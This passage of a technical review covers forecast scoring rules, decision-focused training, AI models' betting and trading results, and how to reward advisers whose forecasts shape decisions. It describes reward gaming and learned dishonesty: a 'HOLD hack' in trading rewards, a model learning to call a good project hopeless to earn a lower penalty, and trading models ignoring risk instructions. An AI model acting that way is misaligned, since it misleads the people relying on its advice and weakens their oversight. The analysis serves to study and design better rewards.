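Every model lost money on average, as the theory predicts for forecasts that are worse than the market's. Poor bet sizing added to the losses. In nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled rule for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly betting but never used it, though the two groups may overlap. Kimi K2.5 once bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on a single match by accident. A log-wealth reward penalizes bad forecasts and bad bet sizing together, so a developer can't tell from the size of a loss which of them to fix. The reward is also minus infinity when an agent loses everything, as happened in six runs, so a developer would need to set a floor before training on it.

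A person with two years' experience of modeling football did better, earning a 5.1% return on 39 bets. But that person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so one season is weak evidence of skill. The five AI models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### A hand-built trading reward

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a hand-designed reward to train a language model for trading. The model, based on Qwen3-4B, reads news, accounts and price data for a large company or fund, writes an investment case, and ends with one of five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The researchers scored each day by combining price changes over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility. They labelled the top 15% of days "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and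 3% "strong sell".

A recommendation that matches the label earns 1, and one with the right direction but the wrong strength earns 0.75. Other errors receive penalties of 0.75 to 2.25. Since this reward depends only on the category, a stock that barely qualifies as a "strong buy" counts the same as one that doubles in price. Separate rewards cover the structure of the text and its use of evidence.

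Small choices in such a table can determine what a model learns. The researchers say they penalize wrongly optimistic calls more heavily because markets fall faster than they rise, but their table, as printed and labeled, penalizes wrongly pessimistic calls more. With that table, a model that used only the frequency of each label would do best by always predicting "buy", for an average reward of −0.055, compared with −0.33 for "hold". Swapping the rows and columns to match the stated intention makes "hold" slightly better, at −0.175 compared with −0.188 for "buy".

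An earlier version rewarded returns relative to the market, minus trading costs. It penalized what the researchers call the "HOLD hack", in which a model outputs "hold" when it should act, the trading equivalent of answering "Unknown". They abandoned that version because training was unstable, which they attribute to combining the reward for returns with rewards for formatting.

In a simulation covering June to August 2024, Trading-R1 earned more than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five of six assets. On Meta's shares, OpenAI's o3-mini got the direction right in 73% of its calls and earned 2.1%, while Trading-R1 was right in half of its calls and earned 5.1%. The test was small, and the training data came from both before and after the test period, so the model may have learned something about how the companies later fared.

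### Training a forecast for an optimizer

Many decisions are more complicated than whether to put up barriers. The owner of a large battery has to decide when to charge and discharge it over a day, and usually feeds price forecasts into an optimization program that finds the best plan. Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model to improve that plan, usually by reducing regret, the profit lost compared with knowing the prices in advance.

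Regret is hard to train on directly. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the plan unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust the forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a smoother substitute called SPO+, from "smart predict, then optimize". Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, write it as

$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\Pi^*(2\hat x-x)-2J(\hat x,z^*)+\Pi^*(x).$$

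Here $\hat x$ is the forecast of prices, $x$ the actual prices, $\Pi^*$ the highest possible profit at given prices, and $J(\hat x,z^*)$ the profit that $z^*$, the best plan in hindsight, would earn at the forecast prices. The loss is zero for a perfect forecast and never lower than the regret. Its slope depends on the difference between $z^*$ and the best plan at the prices $2\hat x-x$, which double the forecast's error. If the two plans differ, training changes the forecast in the direction that raises the forecast profit of $z^*$ relative to the other plan.

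SPO+ would work badly for the river town. Let the forecast be the expected damage $v$, so that a 30% risk means $v=30$. The loss is then $\max(0,\,2v-10)$ on a dry day and $\max(0,\,110-2v)$ on a flood day. With a 30% risk, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 50, but a forecast of 5 has an expected loss of only 30, the lowest possible. A town that acts on a forecast of 5 leaves its barriers down. Between 5 and 55, raising the forecast by 1 adds 2 to the loss on a dry day and subtracts 2 on a flood day, so the best forecast depends only on which outcome is more common, even though floods are far more costly. Elmachtoub and Grigas's guarantee for SPO+ assumes that outcomes are spread symmetrically around their average, which is not true of rare floods.

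Decision-focused training helps most clearly when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Suppose days with flood risks of 2%, 15% and 70% are equally common, but a crude model can output only two probabilities. Training on the Brier score would group the 2% and 15% days together at 8.5%. The town would then go unprotected on the 15% days, and its costs would average 9 a day. Training on the town's costs would group the 15% and 70% days together, which is less accurate but lowers the average cost to 7.3. A model that could output three probabilities would reach 7.3 with either kind of training. Mukherjee and Panda cite a related 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that training for accuracy first can work very well when the forecasting model is accurate.

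### A battery and a drifting forecast

Mukherjee and Panda tested decision-focused learning on a battery in India's day-ahead electricity market. The battery ends each day with the charge it started with, so it earns money from price differences. Adding the same amount to every forecast price changes the best plan only slightly, and only because storage loses 15% of the energy. A training loss based on the plan therefore does little to keep the general level of the forecasts accurate.

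In the first year, a model trained mainly on SPO+ forecast prices that were on average about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high, in a market where prices were capped at 10,000 or 12,000 rupees, depending on the date. The training loss, which included a squared-error term, was lowest for forecasts only 16 to 34 rupees above the accurate level, so most of the excess came from unfinished training. Increasing the training from 150 steps per update to 5,000 reduced the error to 427 rupees.

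The drift became costly because the operator's next step is to lower any forecast above the cap to the cap. Since the actual price can never exceed the cap, this reduces the forecast error, but it can also prevent a profitable trade. Suppose the actual prices in two periods are 5 and 10, the forecasts are 7 and 14, the cap is 10, and a round of buying and selling costs 4. The original forecasts differ by 7, so the battery trades and earns 1. Capping cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but the forecasts then differ by only 3, so the battery doesn't trade and earns nothing.

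The table gives the regret, in hundreds of thousands of rupees per megawatt of battery per year. All forecasts are capped.

| | First year (used for tuning) | Next 1,158 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 4.45 | 3.17 |
| Same inputs, trained mainly on SPO+ | 6.52 | 3.09 |
| Average of three statistical forecasts | 4.08 | 2.43 |

Replacing the SPO+ model's daily average price with the regression's reduced its first-year regret from 6.52 to 4.93, so most of the damage came from the wrong price level. In the later period the drift had almost disappeared, and SPO+ slightly outperformed the regression. But averaging three ordinary forecasts helped much more. It beat all five decision-focused methods in the study, the best of them by about 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. More training did not change this ranking.

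### Calibrating for trading costs

A developer can also train a forecaster for accuracy and adjust its probabilities for the decision afterwards. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) does this for stock index futures, where overconfident forecasts lead to large, frequent trades that each cost money. When correcting calibration errors, the method gives more weight to those that would change the trade most and to times when trading is expensive. These weights depend on market conditions before the outcome, so they avoid the problem of counting floods ten times.

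Over 8,025 decisions in December 2025, the method reduced the average loss by more than 30% compared with the uncalibrated forecasts and cut trading volume by about a fifth. Ordinary calibration, which ignores the decision, achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in losses. All three versions lost money, so a trader who did nothing would have done better. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the method ran into trading limits, 5.1% of periods in one place and 0.2% in another. One month of data from an account that lost money is weak evidence for the extra weighting, though it does suggest that ordinary calibration helped.

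### What this means for language models

Neither of these 2026 studies trained a language model. Trading-R1 is a language model, but it gives a recommendation, not a probability. KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training, but Grady and colleagues report only tests of finished models. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained language models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which amounts to a reward for one threshold, but it used questions with known answers instead of forecasts.

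None of this work compares a decision reward with the Brier or log score on the same language-model forecaster. The crude-model example gives some reason to expect decision rewards to help less than in simple regressions, because a large model can state a different probability for every case. They might still help a language model choose what to research. A proper score gives a finding that moves the forecast from 30% to 40% the same credit as an equally informative finding near the user's threshold, whereas a reward based on the town's costs would credit only findings that change whether the town puts up the barriers.

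## Whether better forecast scores bring better returns

Betting lets researchers compare a forecaster's scores with the results of decisions based on the same forecasts. Every bet has a price, a stake and an outcome, so they can calculate both a Brier score and a profit. A better score may not bring a higher profit, because profit also depends on the market price and the size of the stake.

### One overconfident forecast

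Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, a "yes" share that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and an overconfident forecaster says 90%. A bettor who buys one share gains 10 cents on average, exactly as with the true probability. A Kelly bettor, who picks the stake that would make log wealth grow fastest if the forecast were right, risks

$$\frac{0.9-0.5}{1-0.5}=80\%$$

of all their money. A win multiplies it by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2, so the average change in log wealth is $0.6\ln 1.8+0.4\ln 0.2$, or about −0.29. The bettor typically loses a quarter of the bankroll with each bet and has about 5% of it left after ten. (Average wealth across many such bettors would still rise by 16% a bet, because a lucky few become very rich.)

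The table adds a 45% forecast, which Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compare with the 90% one.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | One share: average profit | Kelly stake | Average change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.263 | −$0.10 | 10% on "no" | −0.025 |
| 50% (the price) | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.240 | +$0.10 | 20% on "yes" | +0.020 |
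| 90% | 0.330 | +$0.10 | 80% on "yes" | −0.291 |

The 45% forecast has a much better Brier score than the 90% one, but it is on the wrong side of the price, so someone who buys single shares would lose money by following it. A Kelly bettor, though, would do far worse following the 90% forecast. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to protect themselves. A quarter of the Kelly stake for the 90% forecast is 20% of the bankroll, the same as the full Kelly stake for the true probability.

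### Where the profit comes from

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive a betting rule for each proper scoring rule and split its expected profit into three parts. For the Brier score, a bettor with forecast $p$ and price $q$ buys $2(p-q)$ "yes" shares, or "no" shares if the number is negative. With $y=1$ if the event happens and 0 if not, the profit at a fixed price is

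$$2(p-q)(y-q)=\big[(q-y)^2-(p-y)^2\big]+(p-q)^2.$$

The part in square brackets is the score gap, the amount by which the forecast's Brier score beats the market's. The last term is the Bregman divergence between the forecast and the price. It equals the expected score a forecaster would lose by stating $p$ if $q$ were the true probability. It is never negative, and it grows as the forecast moves away from the price, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

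Other proper scores work the same way. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes $p$. For a proper score this is a convex curve. The matching bet is the difference between the curve's slopes at the forecast and at the price, $G'(p)-G'(q)$, and the divergence is

$$D_G(q,p)=G(q)-G(p)-G'(p)(q-p),$$

the height of the curve at $q$ above the line that touches it at $p$. For the log score, the bet is the difference in log odds between the forecast and the price. In general,

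$$\text{expected profit}=\text{score gap}+\text{divergence}-\text{liquidity loss}.$$

Liquidity loss is the extra money a trader pays when a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the rest of the order fills at higher prices.

With the 90% forecast, a bettor following the Brier rule buys 0.8 shares and earns 8 cents on average. The score gap is −0.08 because the forecast is worse than the price, but the divergence of 0.16 more than offsets it. If the bettor's own buying pushed the price up steadily from 50 to 90 cents, the shares would cost 70 cents each on average and be worth 60. The liquidity loss would be 0.16, and the bettor would lose 8 cents on average, which equals the score gap.

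The second case is an older kind of prediction market, in which an automated market maker sets prices by a formula based on a scoring rule. A trader who moves the price to their own forecast earns, on average, exactly the difference between the forecast's score and the old price's score, so only forecasts that score better than the price make money. The largest exchanges today, Polymarket and the US exchange Kalshi, match buyers with sellers instead. Small bets on these exchanges barely move the price, so an overconfident forecaster can make money despite a poor score.

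### Better scores with losses

On a single yes/no question, if a forecast is closer than the market price to the true chance, betting in the direction of the forecast has a positive expected profit. Over many questions, a forecaster with a better average score than the market can still lose money on average. Suppose "yes" shares cost 50 cents on ten questions. On nine of them the true chance is 52% and the forecaster says 48%, and on the tenth the true chance and the forecast are both 65%. The forecaster's average Brier score is better than the market's. But someone who buys one share of the side the forecast favors on each question can expect to lose 2 cents on each of the nine and gain 15 cents on the tenth, for a total expected loss of 3 cents. The Brier rule bets very little on the nine and much more on the tenth, for an expected profit of about 4 cents.

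With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can score better than the market and still lose money, even on a single question. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the market prices three outcomes at 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster has a slightly better Brier score than the market, but a Kelly bettor who follows the forecast loses 28% of the bankroll on average. Kelly betting corresponds to the log score, however, and this forecaster's log score is worse than the market's (−2.73 compared with −2.09). The loss therefore comes from judging the forecaster by one score and betting by another. A second example shows that betting only on the outcome where forecast and price differ most can also lose money.

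Gu and colleagues prove that, if trading costs nothing, their rule is essentially the only one with a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster has the better score. The guarantee does not limit the risk, and the rule isn't designed to maximize profit.

### Simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts

They tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, each covering at least 600 events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation used the recorded buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets did not change them. The table shows some of the results for the Brier rule, as percentages of the money staked. Letters mark different prompts for the same model. The last column shows the return from betting the same amount on every market, calculated by subtraction from the published differences.

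| | Score gap | Divergence | Return, Brier rule | Return, equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −3.5 |

Five of the 18 had better Brier scores than the market, and those five earned the highest returns, between 26% and 39%. Five of the other 13 also made money without beating the market's score, though only GPT-5.5 (B)'s profit was statistically significant.

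The Brier rule clearly helped the more accurate models. For most of the others, it did about as well as equal bets, which makes sense because betting more on larger disagreements pays off only if the model tends to be right when it disagrees.

Kelly betting did very badly in the same test, and many models lost their whole bankroll. But this is weak evidence against Kelly betting, because the formula given in the paper divides the disagreement by $1-q$ for both "yes" and "no" bets. For a "no" bet the correct divisor is $q$. If "yes" costs 95 cents and the forecast is 50%, a Kelly bettor should put 47% of the bankroll on "no". The paper's formula gives 900%, and the simulation allowed borrowing to place such bets.

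An earlier comparison in the same paper shows that calibration can be a poor predictor of profit. Seven better-calibrated models, with an average ECE of 0.024, lost 8.6% on average, while three with an ECE of 0.082 lost 7.2%, each using the betting rule that suited it best. The better-calibrated models seldom disagreed strongly with the market, and the more strongly they disagreed, the less often they were right. The difference in losses is within the margin of error, so it is safe to conclude only that better calibration brought no visible benefit. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ECEs of 0.017 and 0.011, made money, but over fewer markets. GPT-5.2 at its base setting was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.013, and lost 4.4%.

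### A month of live trading

Simulations leave out many of the costs of real trading, so Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 a $200 Kalshi account for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, a program compared the model's forecasts with current prices and adjusted the account's positions using the Brier rule. The account had 236 orders filled in 129 markets, paid $26 in fees and ended with $361, a return of 80%.

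One of its better trades was on whether President Trump would sign any executive orders in the week of April 19. Three days into the week, the market price implied a 66% chance. The model lowered its forecast from about 77% to 31% because an order in the news had been signed on April 18, one day too early to count. Trump signed none that week, and the program made $19.

Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its volatility, was 3.35, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 6.1. The researchers also excluded one market with an unclear rule, and this exclusion is not among those they list as set in advance. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm. They present the trial only as a test of whether the method can survive real trading conditions.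 Trading with a $200 account is also weak evidence about larger bets, which would move prices more.

### Prophet Arena and the case for calibration

Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores models on live Kalshi questions. Each model is given the same news and market prices. To calculate returns, the benchmark simulates a $1 bet in every market on the side that the model's forecast implies is underpriced. The 2025 results cover 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports. The table shows selected results, with ranks in brackets among 23 model versions and the market. A return of 1 means breaking even.

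| | Brier score | ECE | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (14) |
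| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 ± 0.043 (10) |

The three measures rank the models very differently, and every model lost money on average. But most of the differences in return are within the margins of error, so much of the change in ranking could be luck. Each bet was also $1 whether a model was slightly or wildly overconfident, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 lost less than Grok 4 despite having by far the worst probabilities.

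Yang and colleagues argue that calibration matters more to people who dislike risk. In their example, "yes" and "no" shares both cost 50 cents and the event happens half the time. One forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is wrong, say, 1% of the time. Its Brier score and ECE are both 0.01. A second forecaster says 67% three-quarters of the time, and the event happens in 67% of those cases. It says 0% the rest of the time and is never wrong when it does. Its Brier score is much worse, at 0.167, but its ECE is zero. A Kelly bettor who trusts the first forecaster stakes everything on each bet and eventually loses it all. One who trusts the second typically grows their bankroll by 24% per bet.

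This is correct for a bettor who takes "100%" literally. A bettor who had seen the first forecaster's record would read "100%" as 99%, stake 98% of the bankroll, and grow it at a typical rate of 89% per bet. The first forecaster has far more useful information, and this simple correction makes it safe to use.

The example is also a weak argument for using ECE to measure safety. The forecaster that ruins the bettor has an ECE of only 0.01. A forecaster that gives 50% whenever the true probability is 60% has an ECE of 0.10, but at a price of 50 cents a bettor relying on it would not bet and so would lose nothing. False certainty ruins the bettor, and it barely raises ECE, whereas the log score penalizes it without limit.

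Prophet Arena's data give the argument little support. In Yang and colleagues' ranking by volatility-adjusted returns, o3 came first and also had the best expected calibration error (ECE), but GPT-5 at minimal effort came 20th of 24 despite having the second-best ECE. The $1 bets are also not a fair test, because the argument concerns people who stake more when a forecast is more confident.

### Similar forecasts, different bets

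In a test on the 2026 football World Cup, four AI assistants made very similar forecasts but bet differently. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had the assistants search the web about a day before each of the 104 matches. Each assistant then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money at bookmakers' odds. The study's Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three outcomes.

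| | Hit rate | Brier score | ECE | Bets | Betting return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.116 | 73 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.111 | 55 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.068 | 103 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.097 | 104 | +10.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 68.3% | 0.4688 | – | – | – |

All four assistants considered the same result most likely in 92% of matches. Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the bookmakers' favorite and lost 24% on them. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favorite and staked more when it was more confident. Gemini had the best expected calibration error and the worst Brier score.

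The tournament happened to reward Grok's approach. Favorites won more often than the odds implied, and anyone who simply bet $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%. By a rough calculation, luck alone would typically move Claude's return by about 15 points in either direction and Grok's by about 8. A tournament with more upsets could have reversed their order. The results show clearly that similar forecasts can lead to very different bets, but they can't show which assistant bets best. (Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market lost money for all four, but Grok made 33% on its five such bets.)

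In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to label the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling. They first trained it on labeled examples, then used GRPO with rewards for correct labels and correct formatting. The trained model labeled days more accurately than the original but earned less in simulated trading.

Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which treats a tiny daily rise the same as a huge one and ignores risk. Taleb's trader faced the same problem, because a rise was more likely than a fall but betting on it would lose money on average. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model on profit, and the result comes from one small model trading one asset.

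### Stakes, fees and luck

The same forecasts can make or lose money depending on how much is bet on each one. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed their trading agent's past Polymarket forecasts with different betting rules.

| Rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stake in proportion to the disagreement with the price | 58 | −55.5% |
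| $10 each, after removing risky or doubtful trades | 42 | −4.7% |
| Quarter of the Kelly stake, after the same removal | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Betting more where they disagreed most with the market therefore put the most money on some of the worst forecasts. This is consistent with the theorem of Gu and colleagues, whose guarantee requires a better score than the market's, but it shows that a rule that rewards an accurate forecaster can cause large losses for an inaccurate one. The quarter-Kelly profit comes from only 42 trades, some of them unsettled and valued at current prices.

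Wang and colleagues also describe Prediction Arena, a live test on Kalshi in which six leading models each traded $10,000 for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often did not follow the risk-management advice in their instructions, and only limits built into the software were effective.

Fees can cancel the gain from a small advantage in accuracy. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 52% and buys at 50 cents gains 2 cents a share on average, so a fee of 3 cents a share produces an average loss. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* finds that the leading election model could not have made a profit on a capped, high-fee exchange in 2020. In 2024, no poll-based model would have profited against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests.

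Luck can hide differences in skill even in long tests. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared trading agents against simple strategies such as holding an index fund. No agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them. A full year of trading by one agent was too short to tell most of the models apart. Telling forecasters apart usually takes fewer questions with scores than with profits, because a few bets at long odds can dominate a profit. The 12% return in the Polymarket simulation by Turtel and colleagues was unusual in being based on more than a thousand questions.

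### Choosing which programs to test

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test outside betting. The researchers asked language models to predict the speed of small programs that run on graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. Measuring speed takes time on an expensive chip, so a developer with thousands of candidate programs would like to measure only the promising ones. A model read each program and gave probabilities for eight ranges of speed relative to a reference program. The researchers then ranked 480 programs by expected speed and checked how fast the best program was among the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

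The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the most useful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.62, but its selections reached 93% of the best available speed on average. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest ECE, 0.40, and reached only 80%. The other two models fell between them on both measures, and the one with the higher ECE again selected faster programs. Selection depends only on the order of the programs, so a model can be far too confident in its speed estimates and still rank the fastest programs at the top.

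The researchers then trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, with each of three rewards. With a correctness reward alone, its selections lost 1.3 percentage points of the best available speed. With a Brier score added, they gained 2.1 points, and ECE fell by 0.11. With the Brier score replaced by one that gives partial credit for a nearby speed range, they lost 1.1 points. The untrained model's results had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three repeats, so these differences are weak evidence that the Brier reward improves selection.

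The effect on stated confidence was clearer. After correctness training, higher confidence no longer reliably meant a smaller error, but after Brier training it almost always did. Brier training would therefore help a developer who wants to accept the model's confident forecasts and measure only the programs with low-confidence forecasts. Calibration matters much more for this use than for ranking.

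Khan and colleagues also used the Brier-trained model in a real search for faster programs. Another model wrote four times as many candidates as usual, and the search measured only the quarter that the forecaster ranked highest, so it used the same number of measurements as an ordinary search. It found a faster program than the ordinary search did on three of six tasks and did about equally well on a fourth. On the other two, the ordinary search found programs that were 5% and 7% faster. The researchers did not repeat the search with the correctness-trained model, so it is unknown whether the choice of reward would have changed the results.

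## Rewarding advice when the forecast affects what is done

In the search for faster programs, nobody measured the candidates that the forecaster ranked lowest, so nobody found out whether it was wrong about them. Much advice has the same effect. A company that launches only one of two projects never learns how the other would have done, so its adviser can influence which forecast is tested. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe when they cannot affect the outcome, but it can reward bad advice when they can.

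### Two projects and one adviser

A company can launch project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 10% chance. It asks an adviser for both probabilities, launches the project with the higher one, and charges the adviser the Brier score on that project's forecast. If the adviser is honest, the company launches A and the average charge is

$$0.5\times 0.5^2+0.5\times 0.5^2=0.25.$$

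If the adviser calls A hopeless and says 0% and 10%, the company launches B and the average charge is

$$0.1\times 0.9^2+0.9\times 0.1^2=0.09.$$

The lie cuts the adviser's penalty by almost two-thirds, but it also cuts the company's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The log score creates the same incentive to lie, since the average penalty is 0.69 for honesty and 0.33 for the lie.

The adviser's record would not reveal the problem. Launched projects with a 10% forecast succeed 10% of the time, so calibration looks perfect, and the false forecasts all concern projects the company never launched. A language model could learn this behavior without planning to deceive. If its forecasts vary, those that happen to lead the company to decide against A receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common.

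If the adviser gives an honest forecast for the launched project, the average Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the project's chance of success. This penalty is highest at 50%, so the adviser gains by steering the company towards the more predictable project. With two projects, the more predictable one is less likely to succeed whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites their proof that no symmetric scoring rule solves it if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. For example, a rule that treats success and failure alike pays an honest adviser the same for a project with a 10% chance of success as for one with a 90% chance, so it cannot always pay more for the better project. The river town avoided the problem because its actions don't affect whether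 the river rises, and anyone can see whether it did. One can then work out what any recommendation would have cost, even if nobody followed it.

### Decision markets and choosing at random

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions. A company would open a prediction market for each option, choose the option with the best price, and cancel all trades in the other markets. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. In its example, the market gives solar energy a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. A trader believes solar's true chance is 33% and agrees with the market about wind. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast.

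If the trader corrects the solar forecast to 33%, the company invests in wind, cancels the solar trades, and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. The trader then earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, and the wind market, where the trader lied, never pays out. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

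Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every option is strictly best in such a market only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company must also scale the score to make up for how rarely it tests each option, most simply by dividing the score by the probability with which it chose that option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

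Suppose the company launches the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Dividing each project's charge by its chance of being launched makes it contribute to the average charge as if the company always launched it. The average charge is then $0.25+0.09=0.34$ for honesty and $0.50+0.09=0.59$ for calling A hopeless. Random choice without the division would not be enough to discourage the lie, because the average charge would be 0.234 for honesty and 0.131 for the lie.

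But the company sometimes launches B, the worse project, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 46%. Launching B only 1% of the time would raise this to 49.6%, but the company would then have to multiply B's charge by 100. The charge for an honest 10% forecast would be 1 if B failed and 81 if it succeeded. Such large, rare penalties would make the reward very noisy for training a model. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, did use strictly proper decision scores to train simulated agents, but in an artificial problem where a bad choice hurts nobody. A surgeon could hardly choose an operation at random, although random choice is acceptable when a website tests two headlines.

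### Paying the adviser in shares

A company that always wants to take the best project can pay the adviser a share of the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that every proper reward for a recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. A fixed share is enough to make the adviser recommend the best project. If the company also wants to learn the project's expected value, it can sell the adviser shares at rising prices. The adviser will stop buying when the price reaches what a share is worth.

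For example, let each share pay 1 if the launched project succeeds. An adviser who gives it a probability $c$ gets $2c$ shares, at prices that rise evenly from 0 to $c$, for a total of $c^2$. With $y=1$ for success and 0 for failure, the adviser earns

$$2cy-c^2,$$

which averages $p^2$ for an honest adviser. Recommending A earns 0.25 and recommending B earns 0.01. This is exactly the RLCR reward, with a successful project in place of a right answer. A model that writes gibberish and gives it 0% confidence does what the dishonest adviser does, choosing something easy to predict instead of something good.

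The company gives up information in return. The adviser earns nothing for an accurate forecast of B, so the company may not learn how far ahead of B option A was. It would need to know this if A became more expensive or fell through.

Even for the recommended option, this kind of reward reveals only the expected value. A certain profit of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 have the same average, so an adviser gets the same reward for describing either one. An extra reward for getting the whole distribution right would again favor predictable options. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a good option with $m$ equally likely outcomes and a bad option with one certain outcome. A Brier-type score gives $1/m$ for an honest forecast of the good option and 1 for an honest forecast of the bad one.

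In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), one action has a 70% chance of at least meeting its target and a 5% chance of a major failure. Another has a 75% chance of at least meeting its target but a 20% chance of a major failure. A decision-maker who hears only the chances of success would wrongly pick the second. Shares give the adviser a reason to recommend the first, provided that their payoff reflects how bad a major failure is, but they do not make the adviser explain the choice.

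In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recover some of this information by adding a small proper score to the share of the result. If the company knows that any two options differ in expected value by at least some amount, it can safely offer up to that amount for accuracy. This gives the adviser a reason to describe the recommended option honestly but no reason to recommend a worse one. If the options might be nearly equal, though, the reward for accuracy has to be tiny.

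When a company has several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results generally rule out letting any of them bet against the project, because an adviser who did so would profit if the project failed. The results also limit how much the company can reward an adviser for changing the company's mind. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who agrees with the price expects to earn nothing, but an adviser paid in shares can earn money without contributing anything new.

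An adviser may also have a stake in the decision, as when a consultant's firm would build project B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this case with payments that, as Chen and colleagues explain, compensate the adviser when the decision goes against the adviser's interests. It assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast.

### Competing advisers and repeated trials

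*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more advisers compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker acts on the most favorable forecast. Suppose two advisers both know the true chances for A and B, and each earns the other's Brier charge minus their own. If one gives A a 0% chance and the other gives the true 50%, the company still launches A. The dishonest adviser's average charge is 0.50 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest adviser loses 0.25 on average. If both say 0%, either can gain 0.25 on average by telling the truth instead. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help an adviser either, because the company would then launch B and the result would test the exaggeration.

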